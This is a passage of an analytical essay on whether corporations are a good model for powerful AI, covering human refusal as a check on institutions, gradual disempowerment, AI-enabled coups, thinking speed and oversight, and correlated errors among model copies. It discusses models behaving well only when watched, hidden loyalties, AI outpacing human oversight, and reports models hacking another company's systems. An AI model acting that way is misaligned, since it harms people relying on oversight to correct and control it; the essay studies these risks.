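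All of humanity's experience with powerful organisations comes from organisations of people. It fits equally well with the theory that people can live alongside powerful agents and the theory that they can do so only when the agents consist of people. Another thousand years of companies and governments would not change the relative odds of those two theories. The estimate of 1 in 5 for the next kind of institution assumes that AI belongs in the same series as the first three, which is the point in dispute.

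## What changes when an agent has no human members

If people can live alongside powerful agents only when those agents consist of people, then human members must somehow have kept institutions within bounds. The usual account gives four reasons. Members need air and food, so an institution can't survive making the world uninhabitable. They mostly share the values of the people around them. They can refuse an order, leak it, strike or desert; the East India Company, for example, lost India after its own soldiers mutinied. Members also won't knowingly carry out a plan that would kill them too.

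An AI without human members would have none of these limits unless its makers built in substitutes. How much this matters depends on how effective the limits have been.

Human members' need for air and food restrains an institution even if they are all perfectly obedient, because a company whose staff are dying stops working. But this restraint mainly prevents quick, obvious harm. Oil companies, for example, sold leaded petrol for about half a century while their own employees breathed the fumes.

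Members' unwillingness to die is probably a stronger limit, though it isn't absolute. On Arbital, Yudkowsky granted that a board of directors might somehow end up pressing a button that turned everyone, including the directors, into paperclips. He thought this would be very unusual, because companies rarely act as one against the personal interests of all their executives, employees and shareholders.

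### Officers who held back

Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, may have prevented a nuclear war. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships were trying to force the submarine B-59 to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to Peace News, three Soviet officers agree that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo for firing, then changed his mind and surfaced. One of the three, Vadim Orlov, credited Arkhipov with persuading Savitsky.

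In a 1997 talk published by the National Security Archive, a collector of declassified documents, Arkhipov played down his role. The danger he described came after the submarine surfaced, when an American plane's searchlights blinded the captain, Savitsky. He said Savitsky could have instinctively ordered an emergency dive, and once underwater, nobody would have stopped to ask whether the plane had been shooting at the submarine or around it.

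It is uncertain what Arkhipov did, but clearer why he could have made a difference. Savitsky needed the consent of two other senior officers to fire. The National Interest's *A Hidden Russian Submarine Almost Killed Millions during the Cuban Missile Crisis* says that two officers' approval would normally have been enough. Arkhipov had a say only because he was the brigade's chief of staff and happened to be on board.

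Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre on 26 September 1983 when satellite data indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm, because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles and he distrusted the new warning system. The system had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. Nobody had ordered Petrov to fire anything, and his superiors might have reached the same conclusion without him. His case is better evidence that a person can usefully doubt a machine than that members will defy their institution.

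Leipzig is a better test of that. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through the East German city to protest against the Communist government. Thousands of armed police, soldiers and factory militiamen were waiting, though some militiamen had failed to report for duty. Three local party officials joined the conductor Kurt Masur in a public appeal for calm. The local commanders, who could get no clear instructions from Berlin, pulled their forces back, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. But nobody knows how many would have obeyed a clear order to shoot.

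### Reserve Police Battalion 101

The members of Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit of about 500 men, had an unusually good opportunity to refuse. Most were middle-aged, working-class reservists from Hamburg, one of the least Nazi cities in Germany. In *One Day in Jozefow*, the historian Christopher Browning (1991) used the later interrogations of 210 of them to reconstruct what they did on 13 July 1942.

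Their orders were to send the young Jewish men of Józefów, a Polish village, to a labour camp and to shoot the other Jews, about 1,500 women, children and old people. The commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, announced this in tears. He then offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. One man stepped forward, and his captain began to berate him. Trapp told the captain to be quiet, and ten or twelve others stepped forward too.

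More men dropped out during the day. Some asked a sergeant for other duties, and some stayed near the trucks and tried to look busy. Others deliberately fired past their victims until their officers excused them. But most of the men kept shooting, and by dusk they had killed about 1,500 people. In *Ordinary Men* (Browning, 2024), an excerpt from his book on the battalion, Browning estimates that perhaps 10 percent of the men, and certainly no more than 20 percent, did not become killers.

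Fear of punishment explains little of this. A lieutenant who openly refused to take part went home to Hamburg and received a promotion. Another man got extra guard duty and no promotion. Browning writes that in 45 years of trials, no defendant had documented a case in which refusing to kill unarmed civilians led to the terrible punishment so many claimed to have feared.

Browning gives more weight to conformity. One man said he had not wanted his comrades to think him a coward. Two of those who refused explained that they had businesses at home and did not need a career in the police.

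The psychologist Stanley Milgram had found something similar in experiments in which volunteers believed they were giving a stranger electric shocks. In the standard version, where they could hear the stranger's cries, two-thirds obeyed to the end. Only 30 percent did so if they had to force his hand onto the electric plate, and only 10 percent if other participants refused first. If somebody else gave the shocks and the volunteer only helped, almost everyone went along.

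Later, the battalion's men usually drove Jews from the ghettos onto trains to the Treblinka death camp, while auxiliaries recruited from prisoner-of-war camps did much of the direct violence. Decades later the men were still horrified by Józefów, but they spoke of the deportations with detachment and said they had only been in the police cordon.

Browning knew of no other commander who had made such an offer. The battalion still killed the people it had orders to kill, and he concluded that the offer "did not matter".

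### Why one refusal can be enough

Some operations need everyone's consent, while others need only enough willing people. Suppose each member of a group has a 20 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others. If three officers must agree before a submarine can fire, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 percent. With two officers, it is 36 percent. But if 500 policemen are ordered to shoot civilians, about 100 would refuse, and the other 400 could still do it, so refusals would almost never prevent the massacre.

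Refusing an order achieves little if someone else will carry it out. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. He went to prison, and other commanders led the army in crushing the protests.

Refusal also spreads more easily when people can see others refusing. When Trapp protected the first man who refused, ten or twelve more were encouraged to follow, but the hundreds who stayed in line had more influence. In Leipzig, party officials had publicly supported restraint before the march began.

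To refuse, members also need to understand what they are taking part in. Many people who made the Holocaust possible scheduled trains or compiled lists and never saw a victim. An institution might divide a plan that would kill everyone into similarly routine jobs. Its members could then help cause their own deaths without seeing a reason to refuse.

The men at Józefów were in no danger from the orders they carried out, whereas Petrov and the officers on B-59 could expect to die in a nuclear war. People may therefore be much better at restraining an institution that is about to kill them than one about to kill somebody else. If so, human membership helps explain why institutions have not destroyed humanity, even though they have often committed atrocities against outsiders. This is also a reason to worry about AI, because the fear of dying along with the victims is the hardest of these restraints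 to reproduce in a machine.

### Whether AI systems carry human values

An AI with no human members might still have human values. Companies train language models such as Claude on human writing, which includes moral arguments, apologies and advice on how to treat people. They then train the models further to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. A model might therefore refuse a monstrous order, perhaps more reliably than Trapp's men did, because it has no career to protect.

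But human writing also contains plenty of cruelty, and a model can learn to predict what a decent person would say without adopting that person's values. Later training may change whatever values the model did pick up. Whoever controls a model may be able to retrain it to stop refusing orders, which is much harder to do with an army.

The main objection, from Jenner and Treutlein, is that a model that behaves well when people can check on it may stop doing so when they can't. Nobody has seen how a model behaves when it could take power and nobody could stop it. Evidence from less extreme situations is only partly reassuring. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. This was far less serious than trying to kill people,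 but it shows that a model that has learned from human writing can still ignore ordinary limits.

Ordinary values were not enough to prevent the massacre at Józefów either. Trapp's men had grown up before the Nazis came to power, and many came from a social class that had opposed the Nazis. Someone who watched them work on the Hamburg docks in 1930 could not have told which of them would shoot.

Storrs-Fox argues in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* that a company can grasp moral matters because its human members do. If AI systems take over some of the jobs, the remaining people can still provide that grasp, but only for actions in which they play an appropriate part. A company might keep an ethics committee and still do something terrible through a department that the committee has no influence over.

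Having people in the right places is not enough, however. Storrs-Fox's own main example is an institution made up of humans, Britain's National Health Service, which gave thousands of patients contaminated blood products despite knowing of the risk. According to the official inquiry, the British state then covered this up.

### AI doing the members' work

AI companies are now using AI to replace some of their own members' work. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that at the "leads" level, AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

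Anthropic based its index on Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. It acknowledges that its own Claude models rated how much of the work Claude was leading. If the models overstated Claude's role equally in both months, the rise would still be real, but the 26 percent would be too high.

About 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any given time in August. Automated systems monitor them and flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reach a human. Employees also supervise the agents they work with, but this central check relies heavily on software to select the transcripts people see.

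Human employees can still object in ways the company does not control. Ghaffary reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and publicly accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", adding to public anxiety about AI. If agents did most of the work, fewer people would know enough to make such an accusation.

### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its institutions without any AI plotting against it. On this account, people keep institutions roughly in line with human interests partly through deliberate choices, such as how to vote and what to buy. But institutions also depend on human work, which gives them a reason to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. This influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without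 it.

A government needs workers to pay taxes. It also needs police and soldiers, who may refuse an order or let the government fall if it mistreats the people they come from. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did most of the policing, the government could neglect its citizens with much less risk to itself. Kulveit and colleagues see an early version of this in rentier states, which rely on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them.

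Competition would push institutions to replace people with AI even if their leaders disliked it. A company that insists on human managers may lose to one that lets AI make faster decisions, and a country that relies on human soldiers may fall behind its rivals. The changes would also reinforce each other. In the United States, about 60 percent of national output goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of national output. If people lost their wages, they would lose much of their influence over what companies produce, and companies enriched by AI could use their money to influence the government.

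People might live well, perhaps on government payments, while deciding less and less. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many people can't afford necessities.

If this account is right, humanity's survival so far offers little reassurance about institutions that don't need people.

One objection is that needing people has often made institutions treat them worse. King Leopold's regime in the Congo needed workers to collect rubber, and it flogged and mutilated people to force them to do it. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that states have committed genocide while relying on human labour. Their argument doesn't require institutions to be just, only that dependence limits how badly they can treat people in general. This weaker claim is more plausible, but the limit can still allow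 very bad treatment.

Institutions also help people whose labour they don't need. Governments pay pensions to people who will never work again, partly because pensioners vote. Norway has large oil revenues and remains a democracy, probably because it was one before it found the oil. These examples suggest that voting and law can keep protecting people after their labour is no longer needed. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its police and ministries, so it is only a partial test.

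Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the danger but leave out feedback that might reduce it. For example, people who see their jobs and influence disappearing may organise, and governments may change course. He finds it implausible that a society would slide into catastrophe "without meaningful opposition", and expects serious conflict even before the most advanced AI arrives.

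Kulveit and colleagues explain why opposition might fail, but not why it would never arise. AI could help a government predict protests and break them up, and companies could use their wealth to shape public opinion. Much depends on timing, since workers and soldiers have the most leverage while institutions still need them, and a strike would accomplish very little after that.

### Rulers who no longer need cooperation

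Leaders could also deliberately replace people with AI. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) discusses how a few people, or even one, might seize a country this way. Plotters have always needed soldiers to obey them and officials to keep the state running. AI systems that matched human experts at skills such as military planning and hacking could do much of this work instead.

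A head of state might replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems loyal to him personally. The head of an AI company might give its systems a loyalty that stayed hidden when the government or army began using them. A small group could keep the most capable systems for itself, leaving everybody else without a comparable defence.

A plot that needs fewer people is also easier to hide. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes a scenario from Anthropic in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Suppose each person who knows about a plot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing it, independently of the others. The chance that it stays secret is then 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000, if 10,000 people know, and about 90 percent if only 100 do.

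The need for cooperation has often failed to prevent coups. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of which succeeded. A few officers can often take a capital while everyone else waits to see who is winning. Governing afterwards takes many more people, but AI could remove that need too.

The plotters' opponents might also have AI. A leader can't use AI soldiers in a coup until somebody has armed them, and legislatures and generals could insist on safeguards before then. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, inspecting them for hidden loyalties and giving more than one institution access to the most capable ones. If these measures worked, an army of machines might be harder to turn against civilians than Trapp's battalion was. But the safeguards have to be in place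 before a leader who dislikes them gains control of the training.

A would-be dictator who relied on AI would also put himself at risk. One participant in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that the dictator would have to trust the AI systems to seize power for him, and could not easily use people to control them at the same time. If the systems turned out to have goals of their own, he would already have got rid of the soldiers and officials who might have helped him stop them.

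## How much faster thinking matters

An institution that replaced its people with AI might also think faster, which no institution has ever achieved by hiring. Suppose a detective is following a trail of ten letters. Each letter reveals where to find the next, and she needs an hour to find and decipher each one. Ten detectives would still need ten hours, because nobody can look for a letter until someone has read the one before it. A detective who worked ten times faster would finish in an hour.

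This is why a corporation thinks no faster than its people. As Yudkowsky put it on Arbital, "speed does not parallelize". A company can still speed up the detective's case by giving it to its quickest employee, taking paperwork off her desk and having colleagues continue at night. But working around the clock at most triples the hours worked in an eight-hour day, and each new detective has to read the file first.

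### The pace of a person, a board and a model

People talk at roughly 150 words a minute. A board of ten directors deliberates no faster, because only one can usefully speak at a time. In a two-hour meeting, it gets through about 18,000 words. If the board meets every two months, a question that comes up the day after a meeting may wait until the next one.

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about three-quarters of an English word. Large commercial models have typically produced between 50 and 100 tokens a second. At 60 tokens a second, a model writes 2,700 words a minute, 18 times the speed of conversation, and would match the board's 18,000 words in under seven minutes. CIOL's *Anthropic Upgrades Claude Fable and Mythos Models With Faster Coding, Lower Costs* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, generates text up to 30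 percent faster than the previous version. Customers who pay double can get text up to 2.5 times faster.

Writing speed is only a loose measure of thinking speed. A model may write thousands of words of reasoning about something a person sees at a glance, and people have many thoughts they never put into words. Comparing how long each takes to finish the same task equally well is more informative.

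Comparing neurons with transistors is much less informative, because the ratio of their speeds is not the ratio of thinking speeds. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip runs through billions of cycles, about ten million times as many. At that ratio, a model would get through a year of human thought in about three seconds. But the ratio leaves out that the brain has tens of billions of neurons working at once, that a large model needs billions of operations to produce a single token, and that the chips spend much of their time fetching numbers from memory.

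### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the time taken by the rest of a job limits how much speeding up one part can help. The same reasoning applies to any project that involves both thinking and waiting.

Let the project take one unit of time at human speed. A share *w* of that time is waiting on the outside world, for example for a delivery, and the remaining 1 − *w* is thinking. If thinking becomes *s* times faster, it takes (1 − *w*)/*s*, while the waiting takes as long as before. The whole project therefore speeds up by a factor of:

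S = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

If 10 percent of the project is waiting and thinking becomes 1,000 times faster, the overall speedup, S, is 1/(0.1 + 0.0009), or about 9.9. A ten-year project would take just over a year, and nearly all of that year would be waiting.

| Share of the project spent waiting | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
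| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 91 times | 100 times |
| 0.1% | 9.9 times | 500 times | 1,000 times |

If a project spends 10 percent of its time waiting before thinking speeds up, then once thinking is 1,000 times faster, speeding it up further hardly shortens the project, and reducing the waiting helps much more.

The formula assumes the project keeps the same steps in the same order. A fast thinker might change them, for instance by running six experiments at the same time that people would have run one after another. It might also find, by thinking harder, that four of the six are unnecessary.

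### What still has to wait

Research in some fields, such as mathematics, involves hardly any waiting for experiments. According to CIOL, Anthropic says that 1,000 copies of Fable 5.2 took 30 hours to put a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. In medicine, by contrast, a trial that has to show that a drug prevents strokes over five years will take at least five years, however clever the researchers are. Better thinking could still save decades by choosing the right drug on the first attempt instead of the fourth.

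A fleet may need weeks to cross an ocean, and a country may need years to build new shell factories. A general who thought 1,000 times faster would therefore gain most in the opening hours of a war, when both sides fight with what they already have, and much less in the third year. The advantage could be large throughout a cyberattack, which needs no ships or shells.

A politician who wants to win an election has to wait for election day and for voters to listen and talk to each other at human speed. An AI could talk to millions of voters at once, but it couldn't make them listen faster. A coup, by contrast, may be over in a few hours.

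Even if the East India Company's directors had thought 1,000 times faster, they would still have had to wait for the ships that carried their letters.

### What happened to software in 2026

Programmers rarely have to wait for slow physical processes, so software should show large gains from faster thinking. One of the most impressive cases is the translation of Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes using Claude to translate its 535,496 lines of code into the programming language Rust in 11 days. He thought a small team of engineers would have needed a year, about 33 times as long.

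Much of that gain came from parallel work. Sumner ran 64 copies of Claude at once, which together wrote about 1,300 lines a minute at their peak, or roughly 20 each. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the copies translated the code in about two days, then spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 errors that stopped it from running. Most of the remaining time went into making the new program work and pass its tests. Even if Claude had translated everything instantly, the job would still have taken about nine days.

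The project also suited AI unusually well. The new program had to do what the old one did, so nobody had to decide how it should behave, and Bun already had tests with a million separate checks. The one-year figure is only Sumner's estimate, and he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

The gains across a whole company were smaller. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software firm whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before merging them. Even with unlimited access to AI, the engineers took ten months to reach the target. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44 pull requests a month, up from 21. The firm merged most of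 these, so merged work roughly doubled too. But when He and colleagues compared developers who used AI with those who didn't in the same months, they could attribute only a 1.46-fold increase to the tools.

Changing a program's code is only part of the work of releasing software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Those who adopted all three generations of AI tools, up to agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They saved 2.8 times as many sets of changes and worked on 50 percent more projects, but released only 30 percent more versions of their software. Amdahl's law would give about that increase in releases if developers made their changes 2.8 times as fast, but two-thirds of the time each release took before AI went into work that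 AI did not speed up.

Demirer and colleagues attribute most of the loss to people, who still have to review code and decide when to release it. In four app marketplaces, they also found more new apps but no increase in total use. That might mean that many of the new apps are poor, or that users need time to find the good ones. The researchers had no direct measure of quality, so a release in 2026 might also contain more than one in 2022.

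### Whether Anthropic's research has doubled its pace

AI research is the most important case, because faster research could produce AI that speeds up research further. Anthropic's safety policy includes a warning threshold for this, which is reached when AI contributes heavily to doubling the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two would have before. Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, since researchers might write twice as much code without getting better models twice as fast.

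On 22 September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 stated that the company's internal measures did not show a sustained doubling attributable to AI. Seven weeks later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's investor filing, which based the decision on the overall rate of progress and on what Anthropic expects from future models, not on what it has observed from current ones.

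METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came in between. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result, that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

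A rough doubling now seems more likely than not, but outsiders can't easily check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* adds that the estimate covers only well-specified tasks and that METR's researchers disagreed among themselves.

Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model told METR they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. They may have exaggerated, and the model was too new to have affected most of the year's progress. But Amdahl's law also predicts a large gap between 12 and 2 if bottlenecks remain. If half of the work had not sped up at all, a twelvefold gain on the other half would make the whole only about 1.8 times faster. Kwa, a researcher at METR, makes a similar argument about Anthropic's programmers. If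 their other work is a strict bottleneck, he argues, even their code output can rise only up to a limit, however fast they code. Others at METR disagree.

### Robin Hanson on sudden takeoff

The economist Robin Hanson has long doubted that AI will have a sudden takeoff, in which one project improves itself so quickly that it overtakes the rest of the world. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, he argued that progress comes from many small improvements made across the economy, so a project that gets much better at one thing still has to wait for others to improve the rest. He has suggested that an economy run by machines might double in weeks or months, but he expects many competing organisations to share in that growth.

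Benkard, a blogger who disagrees with Hanson, reports that Hanson often points to corporations as superhuman entities that work on improving themselves and do not seem to be destroying the world. Benkard answers that slow communication between people severely limits corporations, whereas the parts of an AI could exchange information far more quickly. This is a good reason to expect an AI to improve itself faster than a company can, but faster communication removes only the delays inside an organisation. A company whose departments communicated instantly would still have to wait for its suppliers and customers, and Hanson's argument depends on such outside delays.

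A better reply is that bottlenecks shrink as AI takes over more of the steps. Suppose a research project spends half its time on coding, 40 percent on planning and checking, and 10 percent on waiting for experiments:

- If AI codes 1,000 times faster, the whole project goes twice as fast.
- If AI also plans and checks 1,000 times faster, the project goes 9.9 times as fast.
- If better planning then removes nine-tenths of the waiting, the project goes about 92 times as fast.

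Automating the first half of the work only doubles the speed, and most of the gain comes at the end. The modest increase in software releases is weak evidence against a later takeoff, because Amdahl's law predicts modest gains until the last bottlenecks are removed. But a single step that stays slow could also limit the overall speed indefinitely. In this example, AI is least certain to achieve the final step, because it requires reducing the time the outside world takes.

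METR said it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress at Anthropic. The blogger thezvi wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation would put AI that improves itself without human help less than a year away, though he allowed that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could still appear. He also noted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the part of the report most relevant to Hanson's argument. AI research also involves some waiting, since training a large model can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, and faster thinking does not speed up the chips.

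### Acting before anyone can respond

How much AI speeds up a project doesn't determine how dangerous its speed is. If AI made drug discovery ten times faster, regulators would be busier, though each drug would still need their approval. But an agent could spend years preparing for something at an ordinary pace and then finish it in minutes.

Oversight is itself a chain of dependent steps, because people have to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and then do it. They can prevent the harm only if they finish before it becomes irreversible. Suppose the harm from an attack becomes irreversible two hours after the first visible sign. An engineer on duty who needs 20 minutes can stop it, but a board that takes three days to meet can't, and neither can a rival company that needs a month to build a defence. Regulators and voters can help only through rules they have already made.

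An attacker can outpace defenders without being clever. In January 2003 a computer worm called Slammer, only a few hundred bytes long, infected most of the vulnerable machines on the internet in about ten minutes. It spread without anyone's cooperation, but people had to work out what was happening before they could stop it.

People can restrain something faster than themselves if they set up safeguards in advance. During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, automated trading helped send American share prices plunging within minutes. An automatic rule at a futures exchange then paused trading in one important contract for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. But somebody had foreseen that kind of danger, and the trading programs were not trying to get around the rule, whereas a capable AI with bad goals might try to.

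Corporations have rarely had a speed advantage over the people around them. Arbital points out that a corporation operates among other companies, governments and a public, all made up of humans who think at the same speed. Charlie Stross complained that regulators act years too late, but the companies they regulate also take years to carry out their plans. If an AI thought 20 times faster than its regulators, a month's delay would give it the equivalent of 20 months to think. At 1,000 times, it would have 83 years. We can learn little from corporations about whether oversight would survive a difference like that.

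Overseers could use AI too, which would reduce the difference in speed. Their slowest step might then be getting a person to approve the response, so they would be tempted to skip it. Something similar happened with code review at the firm that He and colleagues studied. The number of proposed changes tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to about 84 percent. Human reviewers also commented on fewer of the changes and approved more of them without commenting.

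*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found signs of the same trend in code from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80 percent of the changes that showed no trace of AI. For developers the paper classes as fleet operators, the share reviewed fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent. The overall gap in review rates between AI-written and other changes was only about eight percentage points, and it disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor.

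These human reviewers slowed changes down but also checked them, so the firm that He and colleagues studied gained speed partly by giving up some human oversight. The firm may not have noticed any harm, since the share of changes it later had to reverse did not rise, but that measure would miss many kinds of defect.

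## Copies, common goals and coordination

Thinking faster does not reduce the number of pairs of people in an organisation who might need to talk to each other. A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten people and 499,500 for a thousand. If every pair needed five minutes a week, each member of a ten-person firm would spend 45 minutes a week talking, and each member of a thousand-person firm would spend about 83 hours.

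Managers spare firms most of these conversations, but they also have a drawback, which the economist Oliver Williamson modelled in 1967 as a loss of control. He assumed that only part of what subordinates do serves their superior's aims, and that the loss compounds from layer to layer. If each layer preserves 90 percent of what the layer above wanted, six layers preserve 0.9⁶, or 53 percent.

This makes a large organisation wasteful, but it can still do more than a small one. Suppose every manager supervises ten people. Adding a layer at the bottom gives the firm ten times as many workers, each nine-tenths as useful as before, so useful work still rises ninefold. Growth eventually stops being profitable because each new layer raises the wage bill tenfold and useful work only ninefold.

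Some of the loss comes from misunderstanding, and some from members' private interests. Arbital gives the example of a company assassinating a rival's chief executive. Even if the plan worked, the people who took the greatest legal risks would not get all the benefit, so they have little reason to try. An executive may also turn down a profitable plan because he fears a lawsuit or wants to spend more time at home.

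### What copying would change

Arbital expects a powerful AI to avoid these problems by running "perfectly cooperative and coordinated copies of itself". The claim combines three advantages: the copies would have the same skills, memories and goals.

The claim about skills is the strongest, since a company can add copies of a trained model without training anyone. Genewein and colleagues point out that a copy can include everything the original has learned on the job. Copies can also pool what they learn afterwards, by averaging the adjustments that each one's experience would make to the model. A human apprentice has to learn mostly from what the master can show or put into words.

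Copies might also need fewer managers. Genewein and colleagues imagine an AI chief executive that could talk to every employee directly. In Williamson's model, replacing six layers of management with one would raise the share of useful work from 53 to 90 percent.

The claim about goals has a longer history. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganism* (Shulman, 2010) considers software that imitates particular human brains closely enough to do their work. It argues that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related copies whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. The abstract of Shulman's talk *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* compares these groups to social insects and to the cells of a body.

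For example, suppose two firms can each afford to run a thousand emulated workers. In one firm, the workers refuse to be deleted, so it has to keep running accountants when it needs engineers. In the other, the workers accept deletion, so the firm can replace its accountants with copies of its best engineer within hours. The second firm will probably grow faster, which would make workers who put the firm before themselves more common.

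Shulman thought superorganisms could make it more likely that somebody would override human values, because they would be more capable and better coordinated than other groups. But he also thought they could help solve global coordination problems.

His argument applies less directly to language models. Emulated people would presumably start with a human wish to stay alive, which competition would have to weaken. Companies already start and stop copies of language models whenever they like, so they don't need to breed self-sacrifice into the copies. This is convenient for the companies, but it doesn't show that the copies will sacrifice themselves for each other.

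The cells of a body suggest that common origin is not enough to keep the parts of a superorganism cooperating. They all descend from one fertilised egg, but the body still has to police them because a few mutations can turn some of them into a tumour that grows at its expense. Copies of an AI might similarly diverge if each kept learning from different work.

### A thousand copies, two opinions

Copies of one mind are likely to make the same mistakes, so they lack the independence that Condorcet's theorem assumes.

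Statisticians have a standard way to measure the problem. Let *v* be the variance of one opinion, meaning how widely it scatters around the average. The average of *n* independent opinions has a variance of *v*/*n*. If every pair of opinions has a correlation of *ρ*, the variance is *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)/*n*. The group is therefore worth the following number of independent opinions:

N = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

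For a thousand copies with a correlation of 0.5, this is 1,000/500.5, or about two. For a million copies it is still about two, because the number cannot exceed 1/*ρ*.

This does not mean that a thousand correlated copies always vote as badly as two independent ones. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) points out that the benefit of voting also depends on how the correlation arises. Suppose that each copy is right 60 percent of the time. The same correlation of about 0.5 could arise in either of these ways:

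- On half of the questions, chosen at random, every copy repeats a single answer, and on the rest they answer independently. The majority is right 60 percent of the time on the first half and almost always on the rest, or about 80 percent overall.
- On six questions in ten, each copy has an 88 percent chance of being right, and on the other four it has an 18 percent chance. The majority gets nearly all of the six right and nearly all of the four wrong, so it is right 60 percent of the time, and a thousand copies do no better than one.

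Voting makes copies that share a misconception more consistently wrong. The formula also treats every answer as either right or wrong, but *Cognitive Cells* (2026) notes that wrong answers to open-ended questions may differ from one another, so the right answer can win the most votes even if only a minority of the agents find it.

### How alike the models are

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic even for different models. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.52 among five models, so the five are equivalent to about 1.6 independent opinions.

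In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. Its majority was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single model 71.8 percent. A majority of independent voters with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94 percent of the time. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings that most people did not share, but Kohli found about as little independence on three other sets of questions.

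Legal questions gave a similar result. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 percent of the time. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and it gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula, a hundred people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to almost five independent forecasters, whereas a hundred models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.3.

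Better models may not solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to make the same mistakes, especially when both models in a pair were accurate. It also found that two models from different companies gave the same wrong answer to more than 99 percent of the questions they both missed, although neither company had disclosed a connection.

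Copies of a single model are presumably more alike still. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had up to 30 copies of a small model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. On difficult multiple-choice questions, 30 copies produced hardly more variety than one. On arithmetic problems with open answers, they gave the equivalent of about six distinct answers when each reconsidered alone, but fewer than two when they debated.

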